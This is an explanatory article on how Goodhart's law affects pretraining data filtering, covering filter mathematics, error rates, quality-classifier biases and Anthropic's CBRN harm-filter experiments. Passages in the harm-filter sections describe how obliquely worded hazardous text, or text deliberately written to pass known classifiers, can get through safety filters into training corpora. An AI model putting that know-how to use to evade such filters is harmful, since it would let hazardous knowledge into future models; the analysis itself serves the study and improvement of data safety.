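# Goodhart effects when pretraining data is filtered by a classifier's score

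## What a filtered corpus is conditioned on

Pretraining data filtering is the removal of unwanted documents from a language model's training text before training starts. These documents may be harmful, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, or just poor, such as spam and garbled pages. Developers usually use a classifier, a smaller program that estimates from a document's text whether it has a given property. Classifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. When developers rely more heavily on the estimates, the link between estimate and property can weaken or even reverse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

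In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer gathers a corpus of mostly web pages and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer then adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to each token given the ones before it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) write the standard aim in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* as maximising the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(x)$ over all documents $x$, where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the document. The sum has no term for whether a document is true or safe to repeat, so the model learns to imitate whatever the corpus holds. Filtering changes the sum only by dropping documents whose classifier score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

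Pretraining corpora are too large for people to read, so developers filter them with classifiers. A classifier gives each document a numerical score, and the filter keeps the documents on one side of a chosen cutoff and removes the rest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of an open-weight language model, describes a pool of 97 billion web documents that remained after exact copies were removed, all of them scored by classifiers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) gives the usual recipe for quality filtering, which is to train a binary classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from general web text, score all of the web text, and keep the top fraction. A harm filter, such as the one Anthropic built for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, instead removes the documents with high scores.

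Developers want to filter on the target property, but the filter acts on the score, which is only a proxy for it. Korbak and colleagues, for example, scored each sentence for toxicity with Detoxify, an existing classifier of toxic comments, and averaged the scores over each document. Suppose one page has 99 sentences with a toxicity probability of 1% and one sentence with 99%, for an average of about 2%. Another page has 100 mildly rude sentences at 5% each, so it averages 5%. Any cutoff between the two averages removes the mildly rude page and keeps the one with the vicious sentence, though the developers may well have wanted the opposite.

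### The conditioning formula

Write $p(x)$ for the probability of drawing document $x$ at random from the unfiltered corpus, and $A$ for the acceptance event, which is that the score of the drawn document falls on the keep side of the cutoff. After filtering, a random draw from the corpus follows

$$p(x \mid A) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in A]}{P(A)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x \in A]$ equals 1 for accepted documents and 0 for all others. $P(A)$ is the share of the corpus that passes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one again. For a harm filter, the developers wanted this instead:

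$$p(x \mid \text{harmless}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is harmless}]}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

The two expressions differ only in the event they condition on. The first does not include harmlessness, so filtering selects for it only to the extent that the classifier's verdict matches whether a document is harmless.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, derive the same form for steering the output of a trained model. They start from an original distribution $a(x)$ and a yes-or-no test $b(x)$, and look for the distribution closest to the original in which every text passes the test. That distribution is proportional to $a(x)b(x)$. One of their example tests is whether a text "is classified as speaking about sports". The result of applying this test includes text that the classifier wrongly labels as sports and excludes sports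 text that it misses.

Dividing by $P(A)$ also increases every accepted document's share of the corpus by a factor of $1/P(A)$, including documents that should have been rejected. A filter that keeps 2% of a corpus therefore multiplies the weight of each wrongly accepted document by 50. In practice, this extra weight can take the form of repetition. Korbak and colleagues discarded the low-scoring documents and trained for several passes over the rest at a fixed token budget, so the remaining documents received all the training that the discarded ones would have taken.

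There is a separate gap between the corpus and the model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) distinguishes defining a target distribution from approximating it with a model. The paper makes this distinction for fine-tuning, but it also applies to pretraining on a filtered corpus. The difference between $p(x \mid A)$ and $p(x \mid \text{harmless})$ comes from how the target is defined. It exists before training starts, and a larger model or a longer run cannot close it, because a better learner only approximates $p(x \mid A)$ more closely.

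### How hard a filter selects

The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log ratio between the two. For a filtered corpus it has a very simple value. Every accepted document has the same ratio, $1/P(A)$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid A)\,\|\,p\big) = \sum_{x \in A} p(x \mid A)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x)} = -\log P(A).$$

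Kumar and Ré (2011) prove this in an appendix to *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS*, a paper on storing uncertain text-recognition output in databases. They also prove that no other distribution confined to $A$ is closer to the original. So once the classifier has decided which documents to accept, keeping them in their original proportions distorts the corpus as little as possible, and any further problem must come from those decisions.

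The divergence is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero for a filter that keeps everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports the share of tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that each of five commonly used filters keeps. The last column is calculated from these shares.

| Filter | Tokens kept | $-\ln P(A)$ in nats |
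|---|---|---|
| Stop words (at least two common English function words) | 50.4% | 0.69 |
| Repetition (limits on duplicated lines and phrases) | 45.3% | 0.79 |
| English (a language classifier with a cutoff) | 28.2% | 1.27 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 2.04 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 3.86 |

The values for successive steps in a pipeline add. The RefinedWeb steps account for 2.04 of DCLM-Baseline's 3.86 nats, and the later steps account for the other 1.82. Those later steps include deduplication, which removes duplicate pages regardless of their score, so the classifier accounts for less than 1.82 nats. Reflection AI's English quality classifier, applied after a round of simpler rules, kept 45% of the tokens that reached it, which is about 0.80 nats.

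These numbers measure how hard a filter selects, but not whether it selects well. A rule that keeps a document when a checksum of its text is even would score about 0.69 nats, the same as the stop-word filter, but would leave the mix of topics and the rate of harm almost unchanged. Harder selection also doesn't guarantee a better model. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues on a pool of 670 million tokens, models that were large enough and trained for long enough reached a lower loss with the unfiltered pool than with any of the five filtered versions.

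### Error rates and the harmful share that remains

Four quantities describe how a harm filter performs at a given cutoff:

- The base rate $\pi$ is the share of documents in the unfiltered corpus that are truly harmful.
- Recall $R$ is the share of the harmful documents that the filter removes.
- The false-positive rate $F$ is the share of the harmless documents that the filter removes.
- Precision is the share of the removed documents that are truly harmful.

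The first three determine precision. Out of the whole corpus the filter removes a fraction $\pi R$ that is harmful and a fraction $(1-\pi)F$ that is harmless, so precision is $\pi R / [\pi R + (1-\pi)F]$. What the filter leaves behind follows the same way. A fraction $\pi(1-R)$ of the corpus is harmful and stays, a fraction $(1-\pi)(1-F)$ is harmless and stays, and the two together make up $P(A)$. The harmful share of the kept corpus is therefore

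$$P(\text{harmful} \mid A) = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)(1-F)}.$$

A corpus might contain 1,000,000 documents, 1% of them harmful, and the filter might have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |

The filter removes 28,800 documents, only 31% of them harmful. It leaves 1,000 harmful documents, or 0.10% of the kept corpus, which is roughly a tenfold reduction. The kept corpus differs from the wanted one because it includes these 1,000 documents (missed text) and lacks 19,800 harmless documents that the classifier flagged (wrongly removed text). Wrongly removed text makes up nearly all of the difference in documents, even if the developers are more worried about the missed text.

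In the example, the false-positive rate $F$ has little effect on the harmful share that remains. Doubling $F$ to 4% raises that share slightly, from 0.103% to 0.105%, because the filter removes more harmless text. The filter multiplies the ratio of harmful to harmless documents by $(1-R)/(1-F)$, so it increases the harmful share if $R$ is below $F$. No reasonable filter does this to harmful text as a whole, but it could happen to one kind of harmful text that the classifier scores as safer than ordinary prose.

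Second, precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 0.1% of the corpus is harmful, the same classifier at the same cutoff removes 900 harmful documents and 19,980 harmless ones, and precision falls to 4.3%. The classifier's error rates are unchanged, but harmless documents now outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one. To get precision back to 31%, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%.

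Two page filters that Reflection AI ran on scanned documents show the same effect in a working pipeline. One detects pages on which the text-recognition model fell into a repetition loop, and the other detects blank pages. Both falsely flag 0.06% of clean pages, and their recalls are close, at 92.0% and 96.5%, but precision is 89.5% for repetition and 98.2% for blank pages. Solving the precision formula for $\pi$ gives base rates of about 0.55% and 3.3%, so most of the difference in precision comes from how common the two faults are. These mechanical defects have fairly clear signs, and a false-positive rate of 0.06% would be hard to achieve with a classifier for harm. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited 975 documents that a safety classifier had predicted to be severe, and confirmed only 2.7% as severe while judging 61% benign.

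The cutoff also links $R$ and $F$. Lowering the cutoff on a harm score removes more documents and restores none, so both rates rise or stay the same, and developers who raise recall this way lose more harmless text. The same tradeoff appears when the filter works on single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that loss on the text meant to be retained increases as the share of filtered tokens grows.

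### Which harmful documents get through

Filtering with a classifier that has 90% recall leaves a tenth of the harmful documents in the corpus. These are not a random sample of the original harmful text, because they are the documents the classifier scored as harmless.

Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents in the example are explicit, meaning that they name the agent, the target and the intent. The other 2,000 are oblique. They contain the same sort of knowledge, but are written like a patent, a forum joke or a lab protocol with no stated purpose. If the filter's recall is 98% on explicit documents and 58% on oblique ones, it removes 7,840 explicit documents and 1,160 oblique ones. Overall recall is still 90%, but the kept corpus contains 160 explicit documents and 840 oblique ones, so the oblique share of harmful documents rises from 20% before filtering to 84% afterwards.

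The filter reduced the number of oblique harmful documents from 2,000 to 840, but they make up most of the 1,000 harmful documents that remain. A developer who judges the corpus by the removed documents will get the wrong impression of what the model will see, because 87% of the harmful documents removed are explicit. Testing the classifier only on explicit examples is also misleading, since the measured recall of 98% would lead the developer to expect about 200 remaining harmful documents instead of 1,000.

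The split into 8,000 and 2,000 is invented, and real corpora have many more than two kinds of harmful text. The general point needs no particular numbers, though. If kind $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the corpus and the filter has recall $R_k$ on it, then its share of the missed text is

$$\frac{\pi_k(1-R_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j(1-R_j)},$$

which equals its original share of the harmful text only if $R_k$ happens to match the overall recall.

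The KL formula also measures the strength of this selection. Over the whole corpus, the example filter keeps 97.1% of documents, a selection of only 0.03 nats. Within the harmful text it keeps $1-R$, or 10%, a selection of $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ nats, which is stronger than the selection the RefinedWeb rules apply to Common Crawl. At a recall of 99% it would be 4.6 nats. As recall improves, less harmful text remains, but that text has been selected more strongly, so there is less reason to expect it to resemble harmful text in general.

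Wrongly removed text is skewed in the same way. A filter with a false-positive rate of 2% over all harmless documents can have a rate of 50% on harmless toxicology documents. In one measured case, Reflection AI applied the MassiveWeb filters, a standard set of quality rules that many pipelines run near the start, to the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected from the web for its final training mixture. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the three domains.

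### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal $G(s)$ but cannot observe it, and so accepts every state $s$ for which a proxy $M(s)$ is at least some threshold $c$. A corpus filter has nearly the same setup, with documents as the states, the quality score (or the harm score with its sign reversed) as the proxy, and $A$ as the accepted set. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy caused by optimisation. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

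In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. When a classifier's score is used to filter pages, many of the highest-scoring pages rank that high because the classifier overrated them, so the kept pages are worse on average than their scores suggest.

Manheim and Garrabrant model this as $M = G + \text{noise}$ with normally distributed noise. Suppose $G$ is also normal, and both $G$ and the noise have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a filter keeps the top half of documents by score, those documents have a mean score of 1.13 and a mean goal value of 0.56. If it keeps the top 2%, the mean score is 3.42 and the mean goal value is 1.71. Half of the apparent gain is noise in both cases, but the gap between the mean score and the mean goal value is three times as large with the stricter filter.

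Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect "cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their environment, calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how much to lower each score. Both are right, because lowering the scores corrects the prediction of quality without changing which documents are kept. In the example, a developer who knows how noisy the scores are can halve them all and correctly predict the quality of the kept corpus, but the ranking stays the same, so a filter that keeps the top 2% keeps the same documents.

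In this model, the goal value keeps rising as the cutoff gets stricter. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), however, found that discarding more data can lower a model's accuracy, and attributed this to regressional Goodhart. Normal noise alone would diminish the value gained from each increase in score but would not cause a decline, so something else is probably involved. One candidate is heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, $M = G + \xi$, and finds only a very weak effect for normal errors. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ turns negative among the top values of $M$. This could happen in a filter if a few junk pages were packed with the phrases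 its classifier gives high scores to, because those pages would make up most of what is left at a strict enough cutoff.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. If a quality classifier learned from ordinary web pages and the cutoff is so strict that only very unusual pages pass, its scores on those pages may have little to do with their quality.

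Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of the extremal variant. In the first, the learned relationship is an approximation that works well enough in the middle of the range, such as a low-degree polynomial that omits higher terms which matter only further out. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* likens the extremal variant to extrapolation and the regressional variant to interpolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. A developer who validates a filter at a mild cutoff may therefore get no warning of what happens at a strict one.

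In **causal** Goodhart, the regulator intervenes on the proxy or its causes in a way that breaks the proxy's connection to the goal. For example, developers who want to keep flagged documents in the corpus delete the alarming words from them, which lowers the harm scores but leaves all the harmful instructions in place.

The example involves editing because selection alone does not count as causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. A regulator who only selects, but is mistaken about the causal structure, gets a worse regressional or extremal effect, which they list separately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies learned scores in a later stage of training, uses "causal" more loosely. In its example, informative answers tend to be long, so a learned score may pick up on length, and selecting for the score then yields longer answers that are no better. A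 quality filter could easily do the same with page length or tidy formatting. Whether this is called causal or regressional makes little practical difference, since according to the paper the two should behave similarly in its experiments.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, someone else with different goals acts on knowledge of the proxy. For example, a person who wants dangerous instructions to end up in future models could publish them in wording that harm classifiers are known to pass.

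Manheim and Garrabrant describe a small model in which an agent chooses its own metric after seeing the regulator's. The agent's metric can be uncorrelated with its goal across all states but correlated with it among the states the regulator accepts, so the regulator's selection helps the agent. They also describe the "cobra effect", in which the regulator creates the adversary by offering an incentive. The name comes from a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A website that made money from having its pages in training corpora would similarly have a reason to imitate text that quality classifiers score highly.

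The oblique documents in the worked example were patents and protocols, not attempts to evade the filter, and the filter raised their share of what remained by removing other documents. Accidental and deliberate evasion may look much the same to a developer who inspects the kept corpus. But the rate of accidental misses should stay fairly steady as long as the web and the classifier stay the same, while an author who adapts to the filter can push recall on new text below any figure the developers measured on old text.

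## Labelling examples and testing the classifier

A classifier must be trained on examples that have the target property and examples that lack it. Expert time is expensive, so developers rarely label these examples by hand. For quality filters, they often label a trusted collection of text as good and ordinary web pages as bad. Alternatively, they have a large language model grade a sample of pages and train a much smaller classifier to imitate the grades. Both methods replace the target property with something easier to collect, and the classifier learns the replacement. Testing has the same weakness, because a good result only means that the classifier agrees with the labels on the test documents.

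### Why a quality classifier ranks by likelihood ratio

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study by Apple researchers, examines the method that uses a trusted collection. The web text came from RedPajama-V2, a public corpus of 32 trillion tokens. The trusted sets included OpenOrca (3 million model-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (1 million knowledge-heavy documents), openwebmath (6.3 million pages of mathematics), a mix of OpenHermes and ELI5 (two question-answering collections), and ARC-Easy (a benchmark of school science questions).

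For each trusted set, the researchers used an existing text-embedding model to convert each document into a list of 384 numbers. They fitted a logistic regression to equal numbers of trusted and web documents. A document's quality score is the classifier's estimated probability that the document came from the trusted set, and the filter keeps the top fraction $k$ of web documents by score.

Nothing in this training refers to quality. To see what the score does measure, suppose that the classifier is as accurate as any classifier could be. Write $p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x)$ for the probability of drawing document $x$ from the trusted set and $p_{\mathrm{LQ}}(x)$ for the probability of drawing it from the web text. (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality.) With equal numbers of training documents from each, Bayes' rule gives

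$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x) + p_{\mathrm{LQ}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{LQ}}(x)}.$$

The score $s$ rises with the likelihood ratio $r$, so sorting documents by score gives the same order as sorting them by $r$. A cutoff at score $c$ is equivalent to a cutoff on the ratio at $\tau = c/(1-c)$. Unequal numbers of training documents in the two classes would shift all the scores but not change the documents' order.

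A page therefore ranks high if pages like it are much more common in the trusted set than on the web. A page typical of the trusted set can still rank low if similar pages are also common on the web.

The conditioning formula from the previous section then gives the kept corpus. The unfiltered distribution is $p_{\mathrm{LQ}}$, and $p_{\mathrm{LQ}} = p_{\mathrm{HQ}}/r$ wherever $r$ is above zero, so

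$$p(x \mid A) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]\; p_{\mathrm{LQ}}(x)}{P(A)} = \frac{1}{P(A)} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]}{r(x)} \cdot p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x).$$

This is the trusted set reweighted in proportion to $\mathbf{1}[r \ge \tau]/r$. Trusted documents with a ratio below $\tau$ get a weight of zero. Above $\tau$, the weight falls as the ratio rises, so the kinds of document that barely pass gain the most.

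An invented example with four kinds of page shows how large the change can be.

| Kind of page | Share of trusted set | Share of web text | $r$ | Share of kept corpus, $\tau = 1$ | Share of kept corpus, $\tau = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 20% | 1% | 20 | 2% | 14% |
| Textbook explanations | 30% | 6% | 5 | 11% | 86% |
| Conversational answers | 50% | 50% | 1 | 88% | 0% |
| Everything else | 0% | 43% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

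The looser cutoff keeps 57% of the web text and the stricter one keeps 7%. Conversational answers are half of the trusted set, but they make up 88% of the text kept by the looser cutoff and none of the text kept by the stricter one. Neither kept corpus looks much like the trusted set, even though the classifier in this example makes no avoidable mistakes.

### Better benchmark results from a worse match

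The Apple researchers trained language models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each, for each trusted set and a range of values of $k$. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating documents. Accuracy on the ARC-Easy benchmark generally rose as the filter became stricter, but for openwebmath it dipped at the smallest values of $k$, probably because the filter selected text that was too specialised.

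They also measured each model's loss on the trusted set used to build its filter, which is lower when the model predicts that text better. If filtering worked by finding web pages that resemble the trusted set, this loss should have fallen as accuracy rose. It did only when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted set. With the other trusted sets, the loss fell under mild filtering and then rose as filtering became stricter. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

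The reweighting formula accounts for both sides of the U. For a model that learns its corpus perfectly, the loss on the trusted set is a constant plus the KL divergence from the trusted set to the kept corpus. As long as the cutoff excludes nothing that the trusted set contains, that divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{HQ}}\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid A)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{HQ}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{LQ}}\big) + \ln P(A).$$

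Since $\ln P(A)$ is negative, every nat of selection brings the corpus one nat closer to the trusted set. In the invented example, the divergence is 1.08 nats without a filter and 0.52 nats at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 5$ the kept corpus has no conversational answers, so half of the trusted set has zero probability and the divergence is infinite. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so their loss rises but stays finite.

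To check this account, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by quality score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the bottom-scoring tenth, so the classifier was in effect filtering the trusted set along with the web data.

They argue that this is why benchmark accuracy improved. Trusted documents that look like web text probably share some of its faults, so losing them does little harm. When they further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile, its ARC-Easy accuracy improved, but training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not help.

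CRISP, another selection method, sorts web text into clusters and resamples them so that the mix matches the trusted set, which is what many people assume a quality classifier does. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, CRISP produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on classifier-filtered data but did worse on the benchmark.

The researchers also asked whether filtered web text could beat the trusted set itself if there were enough trusted text to train on. They used an OpenOrca classifier to select the top 20% of the web text and treated this selection as a new, practically unlimited trusted set. They then trained a second classifier with this set as its reference and took the top 1% by its scores. A model trained on the new trusted set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. However, the "trusted" text in this comparison came from a loose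 filter and nobody had curated it, so how filtered web text would compare with an unlimited supply of carefully edited text remains open.

A gap between proxy and target is therefore not always harmful. The developers' stated aim was to find text like OpenOrca. Tightening the filter moved the selected text further from that aim, but the models got better at answering questions. Someone who wanted a model of OpenOrca-like text would have been worse off. The derivation has no term for benchmark accuracy, so it does not guarantee that the mismatch will help with a different trusted set or benchmark. In the Apple experiments, no trusted set was best on every benchmark.

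The gains also may not carry over to larger training runs. The large models that Mohri and colleagues trained eventually did better without filtering, but their smallest, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered pool than on four of the five filtered versions. Filtering may therefore help a small model because such a model can learn little from messy text.

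The Apple paper also tests whether the score measures quality. A model trained on a cleaner corpus might do better even on dirtier text than a model trained on that dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. The researchers found roughly this pattern when they degraded text by scrambling the tokens in a share of the documents, but not when they ordered web text by classifier score. Models trained on some of the middle score bands predicted the top 5% of documents better than a model trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middle bands are more varied.

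### Length and style as signs of quality

The derivation assumed a perfect classifier. A real classifier relies on whatever features separate its two training sets most easily, and these may have nothing to do with what the developers wanted it to measure.

The Apple researchers found that their OpenOrca classifier had learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than those in RedPajama-V2. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove the bias. It disappeared only when they also sampled the web examples to match the shorter lengths. The KnowledgePile classifier did not have this bias, so it came from the pairing of those two training sets. The researchers note that unwanted features are generally hard to find. Length is easy to measure, but a bias towards a certain tone or layout could easily go unnoticed.

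The web pages used as bad examples can also distort the scores. The classifier used to filter the DCLM-Baseline corpus takes its good examples from OpenHermes and ELI5 and its bad ones from RefinedWeb. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined outliers among the scores from a classifier with this setup and found several unexpected patterns. One explanation it offers is that news-style writing is common in web text but almost absent from the two question-answering collections. In the formula, a news article has a large $p_{\mathrm{LQ}}$ and a tiny $p_{\mathrm{HQ}}$, so its ratio is low however good the reporting is.

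Having a language model grade the examples avoids this, because the good and bad examples can come from the same source. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of educational web pages, a large model graded pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier with 110 million parameters learned to reproduce the grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether such classifiers respond to content or to presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and then scored both versions of each document with three classifiers.

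| Classifier | Rise in mean score | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

At the standard cutoff of 3, each classifier admitted roughly 5–7% of the rewritten documents after scoring their originals at 2 or lower. The FineWeb-Edu classifier had the smallest average shift, but even at a cutoff of 4 it let through about 1% of the rewritten text. The two researchers also sorted the documents into 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every one. They acknowledge that the automatic rewriting was imperfect, and it may have improved some pages by making them clearer. Still, the higher scores are hard to explain if the score measures only what a page teaches.

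Part of the problem was already in the labels. The two researchers gave 100 documents to human annotators, three per document, with the same grading instructions the language model had received. The humans' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, a large difference on a scale where the cutoff is 3. This probably overstates the error on typical pages, because the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting. The annotators were also master's students in a language-processing course, not obviously authorities on educational value. But a small classifier that perfectly matched the large model's grades would reproduce any inflation in them, and testing it against more of those grades would not reveal the inflation.

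### Anthropic's filter for CBRN information

Another difficulty with harm filters is that there may be no labelled documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a filter for CBRN information and pretrained models from scratch on the filtered data. They tried six ways of scoring a document.

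| Method | What the score is based on | Model and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned constitutional classifier | A language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | A small model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | A language model's judgement of whether the text breaks a written set of rules about CBRN content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expensive |
| Holdout loss, finetuned | How much better a model trained on CBRN documents predicts the text than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expensive |
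| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, but the specialised model sees CBRN documents in its prompt instead of in training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expensive |
| FastText | Which words and word pairs the text contains | Orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
| Named-entity match | How densely the text mentions names on a list of dangerous items | Cheapest of the six |

Language models wrote the labelled test documents needed to compare the methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam benchmark. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which does not refuse dangerous requests, wrote the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

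The researchers compared classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 reveals when a classifier does well only on the more common class. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic language model, reports two quality classifiers that had high accuracy on one set of human-labelled web pages but an F1 of 0, because neither correctly identified any good pages.

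On the synthetic documents, the prompted constitutional classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the finetuned one at 0.94. F1 includes precision, so these high scores also depend on the base rate of harmful documents. Suppose a classifier has 94% recall and a 6% false-positive rate. If half of the test documents are harmful, its precision is 94% and its F1 is 0.94. In a corpus where 1% of documents are harmful, the same error rates give a precision of 14% and an F1 of 0.24.

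Two classifiers can also have the same F1 score but make very different errors. On a test set where half the documents are harmful, a classifier scores 0.94 if it catches 89% of the harmful documents and flags no harmless ones, or if it catches every harmful document and flags 12% of the harmless ones. On a real corpus, the second classifier would delete about an eighth of the harmless text. A gap of 0.02 between two F1 scores is therefore a weak reason to prefer one filter to another.

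### When the better-scoring classifier made the filter worse

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small finetuned classifier for the main scan. They also built two extended versions, one that flagged additional documents with the named-entity list and one that added the prompted classifier as a second step. For each filter, they trained a model on the filtered text and a matching model on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered documents from a larger initial pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents.

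The named-entity list made no consistent difference. The finetuned classifier alone lowered the model's WMDP performance, but combining it with the classifier that had the highest F1 in a two-step filter slightly raised performance compared with no filtering.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, a case of distribution shift. The test documents directly answered exam questions, while a crawled corpus holds papers, patents, forum threads and half-broken pages. The researchers also suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas finetuning lets a classifier learn from labelled examples.

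How distribution shift could undo a filter depends on the order of the filter's steps. The second step can have covered only part of the corpus, presumably the documents that the first step flagged. If so, it can only return documents to the corpus, and the combined recall is the first step's recall multiplied by the share of correctly flagged documents that the second step confirms. If the first step catches 90% of the harmful text and the second clears half of that text because it resembles ordinary science, recall falls to 45%. A test made of explicit answers to WMDP questions would not reveal this drop.

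Low recall explains why a filter would have little effect, but not why hazardous knowledge would increase. The increase was slight, so it may be noise, but it could also be real if the filter's recall was lower than its false-positive rate.

The synthetic test documents may also have been unusually easy for the prompted classifier to judge, because it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of that model had written them. The harmful and harmless documents came from different versions, so any difference in style between the versions would have given every classifier a clue that does not exist in web text. Chen and colleagues did not test either possibility.

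Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in image data. In *Data Filtering Networks*, they filtered web images using models that match images to captions, then trained new models on what each filter kept. A filtering model's accuracy at classifying images did not correlate with the quality of the training set it selected. One model with 30% lower accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, was as good a filter as OpenAI's model.

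The quality of the text and images used to train the filter mattered more. When Fang and colleagues replaced a small part of a filter's clean training data with unfiltered web data, its ImageNet accuracy declined only gradually, but its value as a filter dropped immediately, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

Classifier tests are sometimes less misleading than this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared several classifiers of medical text, with each cutoff set so that the classifier flagged exactly 20% of tokens. The filters therefore removed the same amount of text and differed only in which text they removed. Classifiers with a higher AUROC generally made better filters. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and unlike F1, it does not change with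 the base rate.

### The same benchmark on both sides

Chen and colleagues chose the finetuned classifier alone as their final filter. At a cutoff of 0.939, it lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, the 33% relative reduction they report. They found no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, or on MMLU or its science questions.

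The drop is well outside the stated margins, but accuracy was low to begin with. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 33.7% accuracy means it knew about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means about 8%. The experiment shows that a classifier can remove part of a small amount of hazardous knowledge, but not how the same filter would affect a much more capable model that knows most of the answers.

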